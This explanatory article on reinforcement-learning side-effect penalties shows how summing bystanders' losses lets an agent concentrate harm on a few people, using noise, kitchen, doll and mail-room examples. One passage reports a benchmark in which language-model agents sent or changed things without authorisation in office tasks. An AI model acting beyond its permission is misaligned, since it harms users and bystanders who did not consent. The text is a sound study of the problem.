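# Summed side-effect penalties and the concentration of harm on a few bystanders

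## How an agent's penalty comes to add up other people's losses

A side-effect penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward to keep the agent from doing harm that its task does not require. These agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a numerical reward after each one, and gradually settle on the behaviour that collects the most reward. Some penalties measure damage to objects or to the agent's own future options. Others measure other people's losses, and these need a rule for combining the losses of several people into one number. The simplest rule is to add them, so ten equal small losses reduce the agent's reward as much as one loss ten times the size. The agent then has a reason to ruin one person if doing so lowers the total even slightly.

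### Why a task reward leaves room for harm

Krakovna (2018) defines a side effect as a disruption of the agent's environment that is unnecessary for achieving its objective. If a robot carrying boxes breaks a vase in its path, that is a side effect, because the robot could have gone round the vase. If a robot cook breaks eggs for an omelette, that is not a side effect, because the omelette requires it.

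*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argues that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly makes the agent indifferent to all the others, so the agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task. Suppose a robot earns 1 for delivering a box and loses 0.01 for every second it takes, and a vase stands in its path. Knocking over the vase saves two seconds, which adds 0.02 to the robot's total, and brings no penalty because the reward doesn't include the vase. More training does not help, because a better learner finds the shortcut sooner. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a real building also has sockets, walls and wet floors, and nobody can list every possible disruption beforehand.

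The same paper describes side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, meaning losses that fall on people who had no part in the decision. If everyone likes a side effect, the agent has no reason to avoid it. On this view, the thing to measure is the effect on bystanders, who are the people or other agents that the acting agent affects but does not control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for one manager, so the rest of the team can no longer coordinate its own work. This can happen without the assistant detecting the problem. In simulated grid environments, they trained an assistant to increase one user's control over the surroundings and compared the result with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander ended up with less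 control in 27 to 96% of the environments, depending on the condition. These environments are highly simplified, and control is only one part of what people care about.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models changed or sent something without authorisation in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. Without those tasks, the share among successful runs was 4.1%. The benchmark measures how often models exceed the user's permission, but not whether anyone is harmed, so it provides little evidence of how much other people lose.

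### What a state of the kitchen is worth to the next cook

To penalize an agent for other people's losses, a designer needs a measure of how well off those people are. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) builds one from standard parts of reinforcement learning. Its everyday example is a kitchen that university students share. The acting agent, which can be a cooking robot, uses the kitchen first. If it leaves the fridge open, the remaining ingredients spoil. If it cleans up after peanuts but does not disinfect, a student with an allergy cannot cook. A tall robot may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter student takes longer to reach it.

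Four terms describe this situation.

- A *state* is a full description of the kitchen at one moment: whether the fridge is open, where the salt is, where the robot stands.
- A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, or a set of probabilities over actions.
- A *reward* is the number an agent receives after an action. In the kitchen every action brings −1, so a quick cook does better than a slow one.
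- A *value function* V gives, for each state s, the total future reward that a person can expect from s onward by following his or her policy:

V(s) = expected value of (r_1 + γ·r_2 + γ²·r_3 + …)

Here r_1 is the reward for the next action, r_2 the reward for the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less unless γ = 1, in which case all rewards count equally.

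Suppose a short student needs eight actions to make supper when the salt is on the low shelf. With γ = 1, the value of that state to the student is −8. With the salt on the top shelf, supper takes nine actions and the value is −9. The robot has lowered the value to the student by 1, and the value function includes this loss as soon as the robot leaves, before the student has come in.

### The considerate agent's reward

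Alamdari and colleagues assume that the robot acts alone until it reaches a terminal state, which ends its task, and that the students then follow fixed policies of their own. At every step before the last, the robot receives its own reward times a weight:

α_self · r(s, a, s′)

At the last step it receives an additional term:

α_self · r(s, a, s′) + γ · α_others · F(s′)

In these formulas, s is the state before action a, s′ is the state after it, r is the robot's own reward, and F is a summary of how good the final state is for everybody else. The two weights are called "caring coefficients" in the paper, where they are written α_1 and α_2. With α_self = 1 and α_others = 0, the robot is again indifferent to the others. With α_self = 0, it ignores its own task reward. When both are 1, the robot closes the fridge if doing so takes it one extra step and saves the others more than one.

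Since the additional term arrives only at the end, a robot that expects a bad final score might gain by never finishing. The paper proves that this cannot happen with the first version of F below if γ = 1, all of the robot's own rewards are negative, and some policy is sure to finish. Under these conditions, never finishing leads to an unlimited loss, while finishing leads to a finite one.

The robot does not know exactly what the others want, so it uses a finite list of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). The paper offers three versions of F.

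*Expected return:* F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′)

*Worst case:* F(s′) = the lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) above zero

*Negative change only:* F(s′) = Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s_0))

Expected return multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds the results. It rewards the robot for help as well as restraint, so preheating the oven for the next student increases the robot's reward. The worst-case version uses only the lowest possible value, however unlikely. The last version compares the value of the final state with that of the initial state s_0 and uses the lower of the two, so the robot loses reward for making things worse but gains none for improving them.

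The entries in the list may be guesses about a single student, or they may belong to different students; the authors leave this open. Take ten students, with one value function each and a probability of 1/10 for each function. Expected return becomes

F(s′) = (V_1(s′) + V_2(s′) + … + V_10(s′)) / 10

This is the average across the ten students, so it ranks any two final states the same way the sum would. A designer who wants the plain sum can make α_others ten times as large. The same holds for the version that counts negative change. When the list contains people, a formula that looks like a way to handle uncertainty therefore sums over those people.

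*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls the sum across people utilitarian welfare and the minimum, which depends only on the worst-off person, egalitarian welfare. The two are the same when there is one bystander, so a designer has to choose between them only when there are more.

Alamdari and colleagues also give a version with a separate caring coefficient for each person. With the bystanders numbered from 1 to n, the robot's final reward is

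α_self · r(s, a, s′) + γ · (α_1·E[V_1(s′)] + … + α_n·E[V_n(s′)])

where E[V_i(s′)] is the probability-weighted average of the value functions that person i might have. The preprint of the paper, by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), calls this quantity the expected sum of returns. Unequal coefficients do not make it a different kind of rule. As *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) points out, any linear combination of people's payoffs becomes a plain sum once each person's weight goes into that person's rewards: a student with a coefficient of 2 counts exactly like a student whose every reward has doubled. The designer sets each coefficient according to who the person is, and it stays the same however much that person has already lost. The paper mentions the return of the worst-off person as a fairer alternative to the sum, and the restatement by Alamdari, Klassen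 and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, adds weights that are larger for people with lower expected returns.

The formula requires the robot and the residents to take turns. Real households seldom do this so neatly, although a robot that works while the residents are out comes close. When people act at the same time as the robot, the 2021 preprint adds a share of each person's reward at every step, which is also a sum.

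### From values to losses

The version that counts only negative change contains a penalty, which one line of arithmetic brings out:

min(V(s′), V(s_0)) = V(s_0) − max(0, V(s_0) − V(s′))

The robot cannot influence V(s_0), the value at the start. The rest is the amount by which the value has fallen, or zero if it has not fallen. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses the same identity to show that, when each action has only one possible outcome, its reward for preserving future options gives an agent the same incentives as a penalty on lost options. In the kitchen, the equivalence is exact if γ = 1 and the robot always finishes, because V(s_0) then adds the same amount whichever policy the robot follows. With a smaller γ, that amount depends on when the robot finishes, so the robot may have a reason to hurry or delay.

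The loss of bystander i is therefore

L_i = max(0, V_i(s_ref) − V_i(s′))

where s_ref is the reference state, the state of the world with which the designer compares the outcome. For the student whose supper takes nine actions instead of eight, L_i = 1. If the robot had moved the salt somewhere handier and brought the value up to −7, the loss would be 0 and not −1, so a gain to one person cancels no part of a loss to another. Gains and losses to the *same* person do offset each other, because V_i is a single number. The 2021 preprint warns about something close to this: the best policy may still cause side effects and then do just enough good to counterbalance them.

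The initial state is the easiest reference state to use, but Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show that it can give an agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. If a dish of sushi is travelling along a conveyor belt towards a hungry diner, an agent that must keep the world close to its starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt before the diner eats it. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes that reason, but can create others. An agent that earns its reward by rescuing a vase from the belt may afterwards put it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

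Their paper also supplies the general form of the charge. At each step the agent receives r − β·d, its task reward minus a measure of deviation d times a weight β, and d may be a weighted sum of drops in value from many sources. In one of their own measures the sources are states that the agent itself might later want to reach. With bystanders as the sources, and an equal weight for each, the result is the summed penalty:

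r − β · (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_n)

The penalty weight β sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of loss. At β = 2, the robot will give up 3 units of task reward to spare the students 2 units of loss, because the penalty would be 4. It won't give up 3 to spare them 1 unit, because the penalty would be only 2. With a suitable β, the robot cook still breaks its eggs, because the omelette is worth more than the penalty, and the box carrier still goes around the vase. In the notation of the considerate agent, β equals α_others divided by n when γ = 1, α_self = 1 and there are n equally likely value functions.

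Adding losses makes sense only if they are in the same unit. In the kitchen, every action counts as a loss of 1 for every student. If one student's value function counted it as a loss of 2, that student's losses would count double, although nothing in the kitchen had changed. Alamdari and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since different agents may gain rewards on very different scales and it is hard to find caring coefficients that correct for this. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) explains that behaviour doesn't reveal the right scale, because doubling a person's reward function leaves that person's own best policy unchanged. Yet the doubling can change which policy has the highest sum. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), people's utilities are comparable precisely when they can all be expressed in a common unit. Whether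 lost sleep and a spoiled supper have such a unit is an old dispute. The example that follows and all its variants assume that they do, and that a loss of 1 is the same drop in value for everyone.

### Ten residents and one robot

A robot serves a building with ten residents. Tonight it has to do a job that makes 10 units of noise, and it can choose only where the noise goes. The task reward is the same wherever it works, and the reference state is a night without the noise.

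In option A the robot moves from door to door, and each resident loses 1. In option B it stays outside one flat all night; the resident there loses 10 and the other nine lose nothing. Option C is like option B, except that the robot works outside a different flat, where the wall is slightly thicker and the resident loses 9.9.

| Option | Losses | Total loss | Summed penalty at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
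| A | ten residents lose 1 each | 10 | 10 |
| B | one resident loses 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | one resident loses 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

With equal task rewards the penalty alone decides, and at any penalty weight above zero the robot takes option C.

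## Why a sum cannot tell spread harm from concentrated harm

Between options A and B the summed penalty gives the robot no reason to choose, although in A ten people each hear a little noise and in B one person gets all of it. To see why, suppose that resident i's loss falls by some amount δ and resident j's loss rises by the same amount. The new penalty is

β · (L_1 + … + (L_i − δ) + … + (L_j + δ) + … + L_n)

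and the two δs cancel. The penalty stays the same whoever i and j are, and however much each of them has already lost. Nine moves of this kind turn option B into option A. The resident who loses 10 passes one unit to each of the nine neighbours in turn, going from 10 to 9 to 8 and finally to 1, and the penalty stays at 10β throughout. Since a chain of such moves connects any two lists of losses with the same total, the penalty depends on the total and on nothing else. One more unit of loss always adds β, whether the person has lost nothing so far or has already lost 9.

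The same total can come from different distributions of harm. *Credit Fairness* (2026) simulated four rules for sharing a pool of resources over time, and all four produced the same total utility. Under two of the rules, about 36% of the agents did worse than they would have with a constant allocation, while under the other two none did. The losses were small (the worst was 0.96 on an index where 1 means that sharing made no difference), but they can't be detected from the total.

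### Swapping two residents

This indifference is easy to confuse with anonymity, the property that swapping two people's names changes nothing. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin calls it symmetry and gives the example of seven people with welfare levels (7, 2, 8, 2, 4, 4, 2) or (4, 8, 4, 2, 7, 2, 2). Both lists contain the same seven numbers, so a symmetric rule ranks them equally. In the building, anonymity means that 10 units of loss to resident 4 count the same as 10 units to resident 7. Without it, the robot would treat some residents as more important than others.

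Option A consists of ten losses of 1, while option B consists of one loss of 10 and nine of 0, so renaming the bystanders cannot turn one list into the other. An anonymous rule can therefore rank A above B. For example, a rule that penalizes only the largest single loss is anonymous, and it gives A a penalty of 1 and B a penalty of 10.

Conversely, a sum with unequal caring coefficients is not anonymous, but a further loss to any one person still counts the same however much that person has already lost.

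Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, require a rule for combining people's returns to satisfy efficiency, impartiality and equity. Efficiency means that the result improves when one person gains and nobody loses. Impartiality means that the result doesn't depend on which person gets which return. Equity concerns how the returns are distributed. They note that a plain sum satisfies efficiency and impartiality but generally fails equity.

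Anonymity is mostly harmless, but it hides whether the victims all belong to one group. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) compare two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One policy harms only members of an identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans, while the other effectively picks its victims at random. Most people would feel quite differently about the two, but both produce a list of losses with 1,000 ones and 99,000 zeros. Every anonymous rule must therefore rank them equally, even one that adds a penalty for concentrating harm on one person. To tell them apart, a designer needs data on group membership, which a list of losses does not include.

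### The Pigou–Dalton principle

The usual test for sensitivity to distribution is the Pigou-Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. It concerns shifting some of the loss from one person to another who loses less, without reversing their order. The weak form requires that this shift not make the outcome worse, while the strict form requires that it make the outcome better. Moulin's version also allows their order to reverse, as long as the gap between them narrows, but this makes no difference if the rule is anonymous.

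Each of the nine moves from B to A is a transfer of this kind. The strict form requires the penalty to fall with each one. The plain sum stays the same throughout, so it satisfies the weak form but not the strict one.

Moulin also considers rules that apply some function g to each person's welfare and then add the results. Such a rule satisfies the weak principle exactly when g is concave, meaning that each further unit of welfare adds no more to the total than the one before. The plain sum only just satisfies it, because its g is a straight line and each unit adds exactly as much as the last.

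*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) applies the same test to harm, which it calls "malfare". Its measures rank outcomes by raising each loss to a power p and adding the results. They satisfy the weak principle when p is at least 1. When p is above 1, moving harm from a worse-off person to a better-off one strictly lowers the measure. The plain sum has p = 1, where the incentive to redistribute is only weak, according to *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023).

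When p is below 1, the incentive reverses and the penalty favors concentrated harm, which the plain sum does not. With p = ½, the robot would add the square roots of the losses, which gives 10 for option A and about 3.2 for option B. It would choose to harm one resident severely rather than ten slightly, as long as the one resident's loss stayed below 100.

### How all the noise ends up at one door

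Even so, a robot with a summed penalty will often concentrate harm. One reason is that when two options have equal totals, the robot chooses the one with the higher task reward. Suppose that walking from door to door, as in option A, reduces the robot's task reward by 0.01 compared with staying in one place, as in option B. The penalties are the same, so the robot chooses B. One resident then loses 10 instead of 1 so that the robot can gain 0.01 of task reward.

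The task reward can also favour spreading, for instance if the flat in option B is far from the robot's charger. But spreading a burden usually takes extra steps, so small differences in task reward probably favour concentration more often.

An experiment by Alamdari and colleagues produced a tie of this kind. Two agents in a grid world each have to build a box, and they share the only key to the factory. If the first agent uses the key and then returns it, it gets a reward of −25 and the second agent gets −33. If it lets the second agent go first, the rewards are swapped. Both options add up to −58. With its own reward weighted at 1, the first agent keeps the key if its coefficient for the other agent is below about 0.01, goes first and returns the key if the coefficient is between about 0.01 and 1, and waits if it is above 1. At exactly 1, its reward gives it no reason to prefer going first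 or waiting.

The other reason doesn't need a tie. Suppose the robot can divide the 10 units of noise among the residents however it likes, and let x_i be the number of units at resident i's door. Resident 1 has the slightly thicker wall and loses 0.99 per unit of noise. Everyone else loses 1.00. Since the x_i add up to 10, the total loss is

0.99 · x_1 + 1.00 · (x_2 + … + x_10) = 10 − 0.01 · x_1

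Every unit that the robot moves to resident 1's door lowers the total by 0.01, so the minimum is at x_1 = 10, with a total of 9.9 (option C). An even spread would total 9.99. (Option A leaves out the thicker wall and rounds resident 1's loss up to 1.) Compared with the even spread, the nine neighbours each lose 1 less, and resident 1 loses 8.91 more. The robot has increased one person's loss tenfold to reduce the total by 0.09, less than 1%.

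The size of the difference doesn't matter. All the noise would still go to resident 1's door if that resident lost 0.9999 per unit, but none of it would at 1.01. A tiny change in one wall, or a tiny error in the robot's estimate of it, can therefore move a resident from bearing all the noise to bearing none.

This is a case of a general result about linear programmes, which minimize or maximize a linear quantity within linear limits. With three residents, the possible divisions of the noise form a triangle. At each corner one resident gets all the noise, and the even split is in the middle. With ten residents, the shape has ten corners.

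If a linear programme has an optimum, at least one optimum lies at a corner. A proof from the University of Cambridge starts with an optimum that is not at a corner. From there, one can move a little in some direction, or in the opposite direction, without breaking any of the limits. In the building, the robot could shift some noise from resident 3 to resident 4, or from 4 to 3. If one shift raised the total, the other would lower it, so the starting point would not be an optimum. Neither shift therefore changes the total, and the robot can keep shifting noise until one of the two residents has none left. Repeating this leads to a corner.

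The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *The Fundamental Theorem of Linear Programming* adds that if two corners are both optimal, so is every point on the line between them. When all ten residents lose exactly 1 per unit, every corner is optimal, and so is the even split. Once one resident's loss per unit is lower than everyone else's, only that resident's corner is optimal.

The same thing happens with benefits. In Moulin's example, people sharing a fitness room each like one of five radio stations. Maximizing the sum means playing the most popular station all the time, which he calls the "tyranny of the majority". A mixture is equally good only if the leading stations tie. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) gives an example with three agents and two options. Two agents receive 1 from the first option and nothing from the second, while the third receives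 nothing from the first and 1 from the second. If the first option is chosen with probability q, the expected total is 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. This is highest at q = 1, where the third agent never receives anything.

Moulin also gives an example with a burden, in which a town lies along a line and needs a site for toxic waste. Everybody wants to live as far from the site as possible. The sum of the distances is greatest when the site is at whichever end of the town is farther from the average resident, so the people who live at that end get the waste next door.

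### When the noise spreads out anyway

The argument assumes that a resident's tenth unit of noise does as much harm as the first. Often it does more, because a little noise is a nuisance but a lot ruins a night's sleep. Suppose each further unit at the same door harms that resident by 0.1 more than the one before. The second unit at resident 1's door then does 1.09 of harm, more than the 1.00 from a neighbour's first unit. The robot now minimises the penalty by giving everyone one unit, for a total of 9.99, compared with 14.4 for putting all ten at resident 1's door. The penalty is still a plain sum, and the spreading comes from the residents' own value functions. Economists have long used this reasoning to argue that a sum of welfare can favour equal incomes, because extra money does less for someone who already has plenty.

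The losses have to rise steeply enough to outweigh the differences between people. If each further unit added only 0.001 more to the loss than the one before, the tenth unit at resident 1's door would add 0.999, which is still less than 1.00, so all ten units would go there.

In the shared kitchen of Alamdari and colleagues, a student loses 1 for each action, so with γ = 1 the tenth step of delay adds as much to the loss as the first. With a smaller discount factor, later steps add less. If a student needs eight steps to make supper and γ = 0.9, the first step of delay adds 0.9^8, or about 0.43, and the tenth adds 0.9^17, or about 0.17. The total loss from ten steps of delay is about 4.3 if ten such students take one each, but about 2.8 if one student takes them all. The robot therefore has a reason to put all the delay on one student even when the students are identical. The same can happen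 without discounting, for instance if the first noise wakes a resident for the night and later noises make little difference.

A limit on how much harm one person can receive also prevents the extreme result. If no door can get more than 3 units, the robot puts 3 at resident 1's door and has 7 left. The other nine residents tie, so it may put 3 at a second door, 3 at a third and 1 at a fourth, leaving six residents with no noise. Only a limit of 1 unit per door would force an even split.

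Finally, the robot may have an option that harms nobody, which matters in a well-known objection to adding up utilities. According to *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), a strict sum might require a healthy person to give a kidney to a stranger, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. Beckers and colleagues discuss a harsher version, in which a hospital could kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. They point out that adding up *harms* avoids the conclusion that the hospital should kill him if everyone's present state of health is the default, because killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms no one. The summed penalty gives the same answer if the reference state is what would have happened without the robot. The patients die in that state too, so their deaths add no loss, and saving them cancels none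 of Billy's loss.

Alamdari and colleagues found the same difference in a grid world where an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for the others. When rewarded for the others' expected return, the agent moved the doll closer to most of them. When penalized only for negative change, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one of them.

### Turning up the penalty weight

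A harmless option usually reduces task reward, so whether the robot chooses it depends on the penalty weight β. Suppose the robot could wait until everyone has gone out, but would lose 3 units of task reward by doing so. At β = 1 it waits, because option C would bring a penalty of 9.9. At β = 0.2 the penalty for option C is only 1.98, so the robot makes all the noise outside resident 1's door.

If every option harms someone, a larger weight doesn't help, because it multiplies all the totals by the same number.

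| Penalty weight β | Penalty for an even spread | Penalty for all noise at resident 1's door | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.99 | 9.90 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 999 | 990 | 9 |

Raising the weight β never changes which option has the lower penalty, and it widens the gap in favour of concentration. A designer who raises the weight to make the robot more careful can even cause concentration that a smaller weight would have prevented. Suppose the robot can only spread the noise evenly or concentrate it on resident 1, and staying at resident 1's door reduces its task reward by 0.05. At β = 0.5, concentrating the noise reduces the penalty by 0.045, which is less than the lost reward, so the robot spreads the noise evenly. At β = 1, the reduction is 0.09, so resident 1 gets all ten units.

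Raising one person's coefficient does change the order. If resident 1's losses counted double, each unit of noise at that door would add 1.98 to the weighted total, and the robot would take the noise elsewhere. But the sum is still linear, so the burden moves to other people. In another of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses one agent's garden. When the acting agent gives the garden's owner a coefficient of 10, it builds a fence at a loss of 50 to itself, and the third agent has to take the long way round.

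## How a few people are sacrificed for small savings elsewhere

In the noise example, resident 1 loses a lot so that nine neighbours each lose slightly less. A robot can also harm one resident to make the others better off than before, or to save itself some work. A penalty that counts only losses stops the robot from harming someone for other people's gains, but still allows it to harm someone to reduce other people's losses or its own work.

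### What one resident's loss can pay for

Suppose the building has one shopping trolley, near resident 1's door, and each step to reach it is a loss of 1. If the robot parks the trolley at the far end of the corridor, resident 1 walks 8 more steps and each of the nine neighbours walks 1 fewer. The ten values rise by 1 in total, so a robot rewarded with everyone's expected return moves the trolley. A robot subject to the summed penalty leaves it where it is, because moving it brings a penalty of 8β, which the neighbours' gains do not reduce, and leaving it brings none.

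There are no gains to ignore in the noise case, or in the case where the robot could wait until everyone has gone out but would lose 3 units of task reward by waiting. The two robots therefore make the same choice in both cases.

| Loss to resident 1 | What the loss pays for | Robot rewarded for everyone's value | Robot penalized for losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | nine neighbours gain 1 each | moves the trolley | leaves the trolley |
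| 9.9 | nine neighbours avoid a loss of 1 each | makes all the noise at resident 1's door | makes all the noise at resident 1's door |
| 9.9 | the robot keeps 3 units of task reward (penalty weight 0.2) | works at once | works at once |

Whether a saved step counts as a gain or an avoided loss depends on the reference state. Suppose the robot has to move the trolley to clean the floor. One free spot is 1 step farther than before for each of the nine neighbours, and another is 8 steps farther for resident 1 alone. Choosing the second spot again saves each neighbour one step and makes resident 1 walk eight more, but the saved steps are now avoided losses. The penalty is 9β for the first spot and 8β for the second, so the robot chooses the second. Counting only losses protects resident 1 as long as the robot can leave the trolley where it was.

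### Billy and the five patients

In the organ donation case of Beckers and colleagues, killing Billy would save five patients. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, killing him gives a total utility of 5, and leaving him alone gives 1. Minimizing total harm still favors leaving him alone, since that causes a harm of 0 and killing him causes a harm of 1, provided that the default, the level below which a person counts as harmed, is everyone's current state of health.

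This works only if a patient's "current state of health" includes the course of the illness. If the default were survival, the paper's own definition would count five harms when the hospital leaves Billy alone, because a transplant would have prevented each death. The total would be 5 against 1, so the hospital should kill him after all. A value function avoids this problem because it is a forecast, so a dying patient's value is already low at the start and the death does not count as a further loss.

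Treating the patients' deaths as the default has a problem, which Beckers and colleagues raise against a rival definition of harm by Richens, Beard and Thompson. In that definition, the default is what happens without treatment, so a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody. Beckers and colleagues think that where effective treatments exist, the default should be that the patient is cured. Adding up harms cannot determine which default to use, so a designer who agrees with them but still treats the patients' deaths as given in Billy's case must decide beforehand that patients have a claim to an available drug but not to Billy's organs.

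Billy also loses his protection if the robot caused the five patients' condition. Suppose a surgical robot has injured five people, and only Billy's organs can save them. In the world without the robot, all six are well. Compared with that world, leaving Billy alone means five losses and killing him means one, so the summed penalty favours killing him.

The designer could instead compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The five then die in the reference state too, so Billy is safe. But the robot would no longer have a reason to treat the people it injured, even with a drug that harms no one.

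### Where the doll ends up

In the doll experiment of Alamdari and colleagues, six agents enter a grid world separately, each through its own entrance. Each agent's task is to walk to the doll, play with it and leave by the same entrance, with a reward of −1 per step. Agent 1, the acting agent, gives its own reward a weight of 1 and the summary of the agents' values a weight of 10. Each agent's value function has the same probability, and the best policy depends on the rule used to summarize the values.

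| Rule for agent 1's additional reward | Where agent 1 leaves the doll |
|---|---|
| none | nowhere: it takes the doll away |
| its own ability to do the task again | at its own entrance |
| expected return | as close as possible to most of the agents |
| worst case | where the farthest agent has the shortest walk |
| negative change only | where it was, because moving it would harm agent 6 |

A small calculation shows why the expected-return rule favours the majority. Since each agent walks to the doll and back, moving the doll one step farther away adds two steps to the trip. Suppose a new spot is one step closer for five agents and one step farther for agent 6. The average value then rises by

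(5 · 2 − 2) / 6 ≈ 1.33

At a coefficient of 10, this is worth about 13.3, so without discounting, agent 1 would walk up to 13 extra steps to put the doll there. Under the negative-change rule, only agent 6's two steps count. The penalty is then 10 · 2/6, or about 3.3, and agent 1 has no reason to move the doll.

The protection is very strict. Even if the new spot saved the other five agents 100 steps each, the penalty would still be 3.3, with no reward for helping them. This may be acceptable for a robot that delivers boxes, since nobody asked it to rearrange the building, but it would be a poor rule for a robot meant to improve the building, unless the task reward already includes those improvements.

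The rule kept the doll in place to spare agent 6, but that protection also disappears once the doll has to move. Suppose agent 1's task is to clear the spot where the doll lies, and agent 1 can move it to either of two equally convenient places. The first adds 2 steps to each of five agents' trips, and the second adds 8 steps to agent 6's trip alone. Alamdari and colleagues did not run this variant, but under their formula the total loss is 10 for the first place and 8 for the second, so agent 1 would choose the second and agent 6 would bear the whole loss.

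### The key that agent E cannot reach

In another of their experiments, a bystander is disadvantaged for the acting agent's convenience. The acting agent picks up the key to a mail room, collects a package and must then leave the key in one of three places. Five other agents, A to E, may want to collect a package later, but not all of them can enter every room. The acting agent receives a reward of −1 for each step.

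The additional reward in this experiment uses options instead of value functions. In reinforcement learning, options are skills that an agent can begin only in certain states. Here the option is collecting a package, which an agent can begin only if it can reach the key. The acting agent receives the caring coefficient times the probability that the next agent can begin collecting a package. Each of the five agents is equally likely to come next, so this probability is the share of agents who can reach the key.

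| Caring coefficient | Where the key goes | Who can reach it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1 | C and D | 40% |
| 5 | Room 2 | A, B, C and D | 80% |
| 25 | Common Area | all five | 100% |

We can infer from these choices roughly how much farther the Common Area was than Room 2, if we ignore discounting. Each agent has a probability of 0.2, so agent E's access is worth 0.2 steps times the coefficient. At a coefficient of 5, that is one step, and the acting agent still chose Room 2, so the Common Area must be at least one step farther. At a coefficient of 25, it is five steps, and the acting agent went to the Common Area, so the extra distance is at most five steps.

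At the middle setting, the acting agent shuts agent E out of the mail room to save between one and five steps. No other agent needed E to be shut out, since A, B, C and D can all reach the Common Area too. Access for A and B together is worth 0.4 steps at a coefficient of 1 and 2 steps at a coefficient of 5, so Room 2 is only one or two steps farther than Room 1. At the lowest setting, the acting agent shuts out A and B, as well as E, to save a step or two.

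Counting only losses would not help E. If the key had started in the Common Area, the lost-access penalty for shutting E out would be 0.2 times the coefficient, the same amount the acting agent gives up under the original rule.

Part of the problem is that the rule counts access as 1 and no access as 0, whether the package contains medicine or a catalogue. With value functions and γ = 1, an agent that searches for the key forever at −1 per step has an unlimited loss, so any coefficient above zero would send the acting agent to the Common Area.

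The kitchen experiments of Alamdari and colleagues come close to having an unlimited loss. An open fridge or peanut traces can stop the next cook altogether, so with both weights at 1 the robot takes one extra step to close the fridge and two to disinfect the kitchen. But even a tiny probability of a truly unlimited loss would outweigh everything else in the expected return.

### A longer list of bystanders

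Alamdari and colleagues describe the coefficient as a budget: it is how much reward the acting agent will give up so that someone can carry out the option. With five equally likely agents, each gets a fifth of the budget. In general, if the additional reward is an average over n people, a loss of L_i to person i reduces the robot's reward by

α_others · L_i / n

The weight given to one person's loss therefore shrinks as 1/n. The table shows how much task reward the robot would give up to prevent one resident from losing 10, as in option B, when the coefficient is 5.

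| People on the list | Weight per person | Task reward the robot gives up to prevent a loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

If every step reduces the task reward by 1, a robot in a building with 100 residents won't take one step to spare one of them a loss of 10, even if the other 99 have nothing at stake. In the mail room, adding 20 agents who can reach every room would lower E's share from 1/5 to 1/25, so even at a coefficient of 25, E's access would be worth only one step. A designer who lengthens the list to be more inclusive can therefore make the robot give less weight to the people already on it.

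Averaging the residents' losses instead of summing them dilutes each resident's loss relative to the robot's own reward, but it doesn't change how the losses weigh against one another.

One remedy is to scale the coefficient with n, which turns the average back into a plain sum with a fixed penalty weight β. The loss of 10 then counts the same in a building of any size, but trivial losses add up. At β = 1, a hum that causes each of 1,000 residents a loss of 0.01 brings a penalty of 10, enough to make the robot abandon a job worth 9.

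The coefficient can also be set too high. In the box-building experiment of Alamdari and colleagues, a high coefficient led the first agent to carry extra materials to the factory for the second, and the two agents' average reward fell. This experiment used the expected-return rule, which rewards help. A penalty on losses alone gives the robot no reason to help in this way, but a large enough weight still makes it give up useful work to avoid small losses.

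### When the majority wins every dispute

Agent E and agent 6 are each a minority of one, but a plain sum does not always produce a tyranny of the majority, in which the majority gets its way in every disputed case, however much the minority loses. The sum depends on the size of each loss as well as the number of people who lose. If one option takes 1 from each of nine residents and another takes 10 from resident 1, the first option has the smaller total, 9 against 10, and resident 1 is spared. In the doll world, the larger group tends to win because every step counts the same for everyone and each move of the doll changes all the distances by similar amounts.

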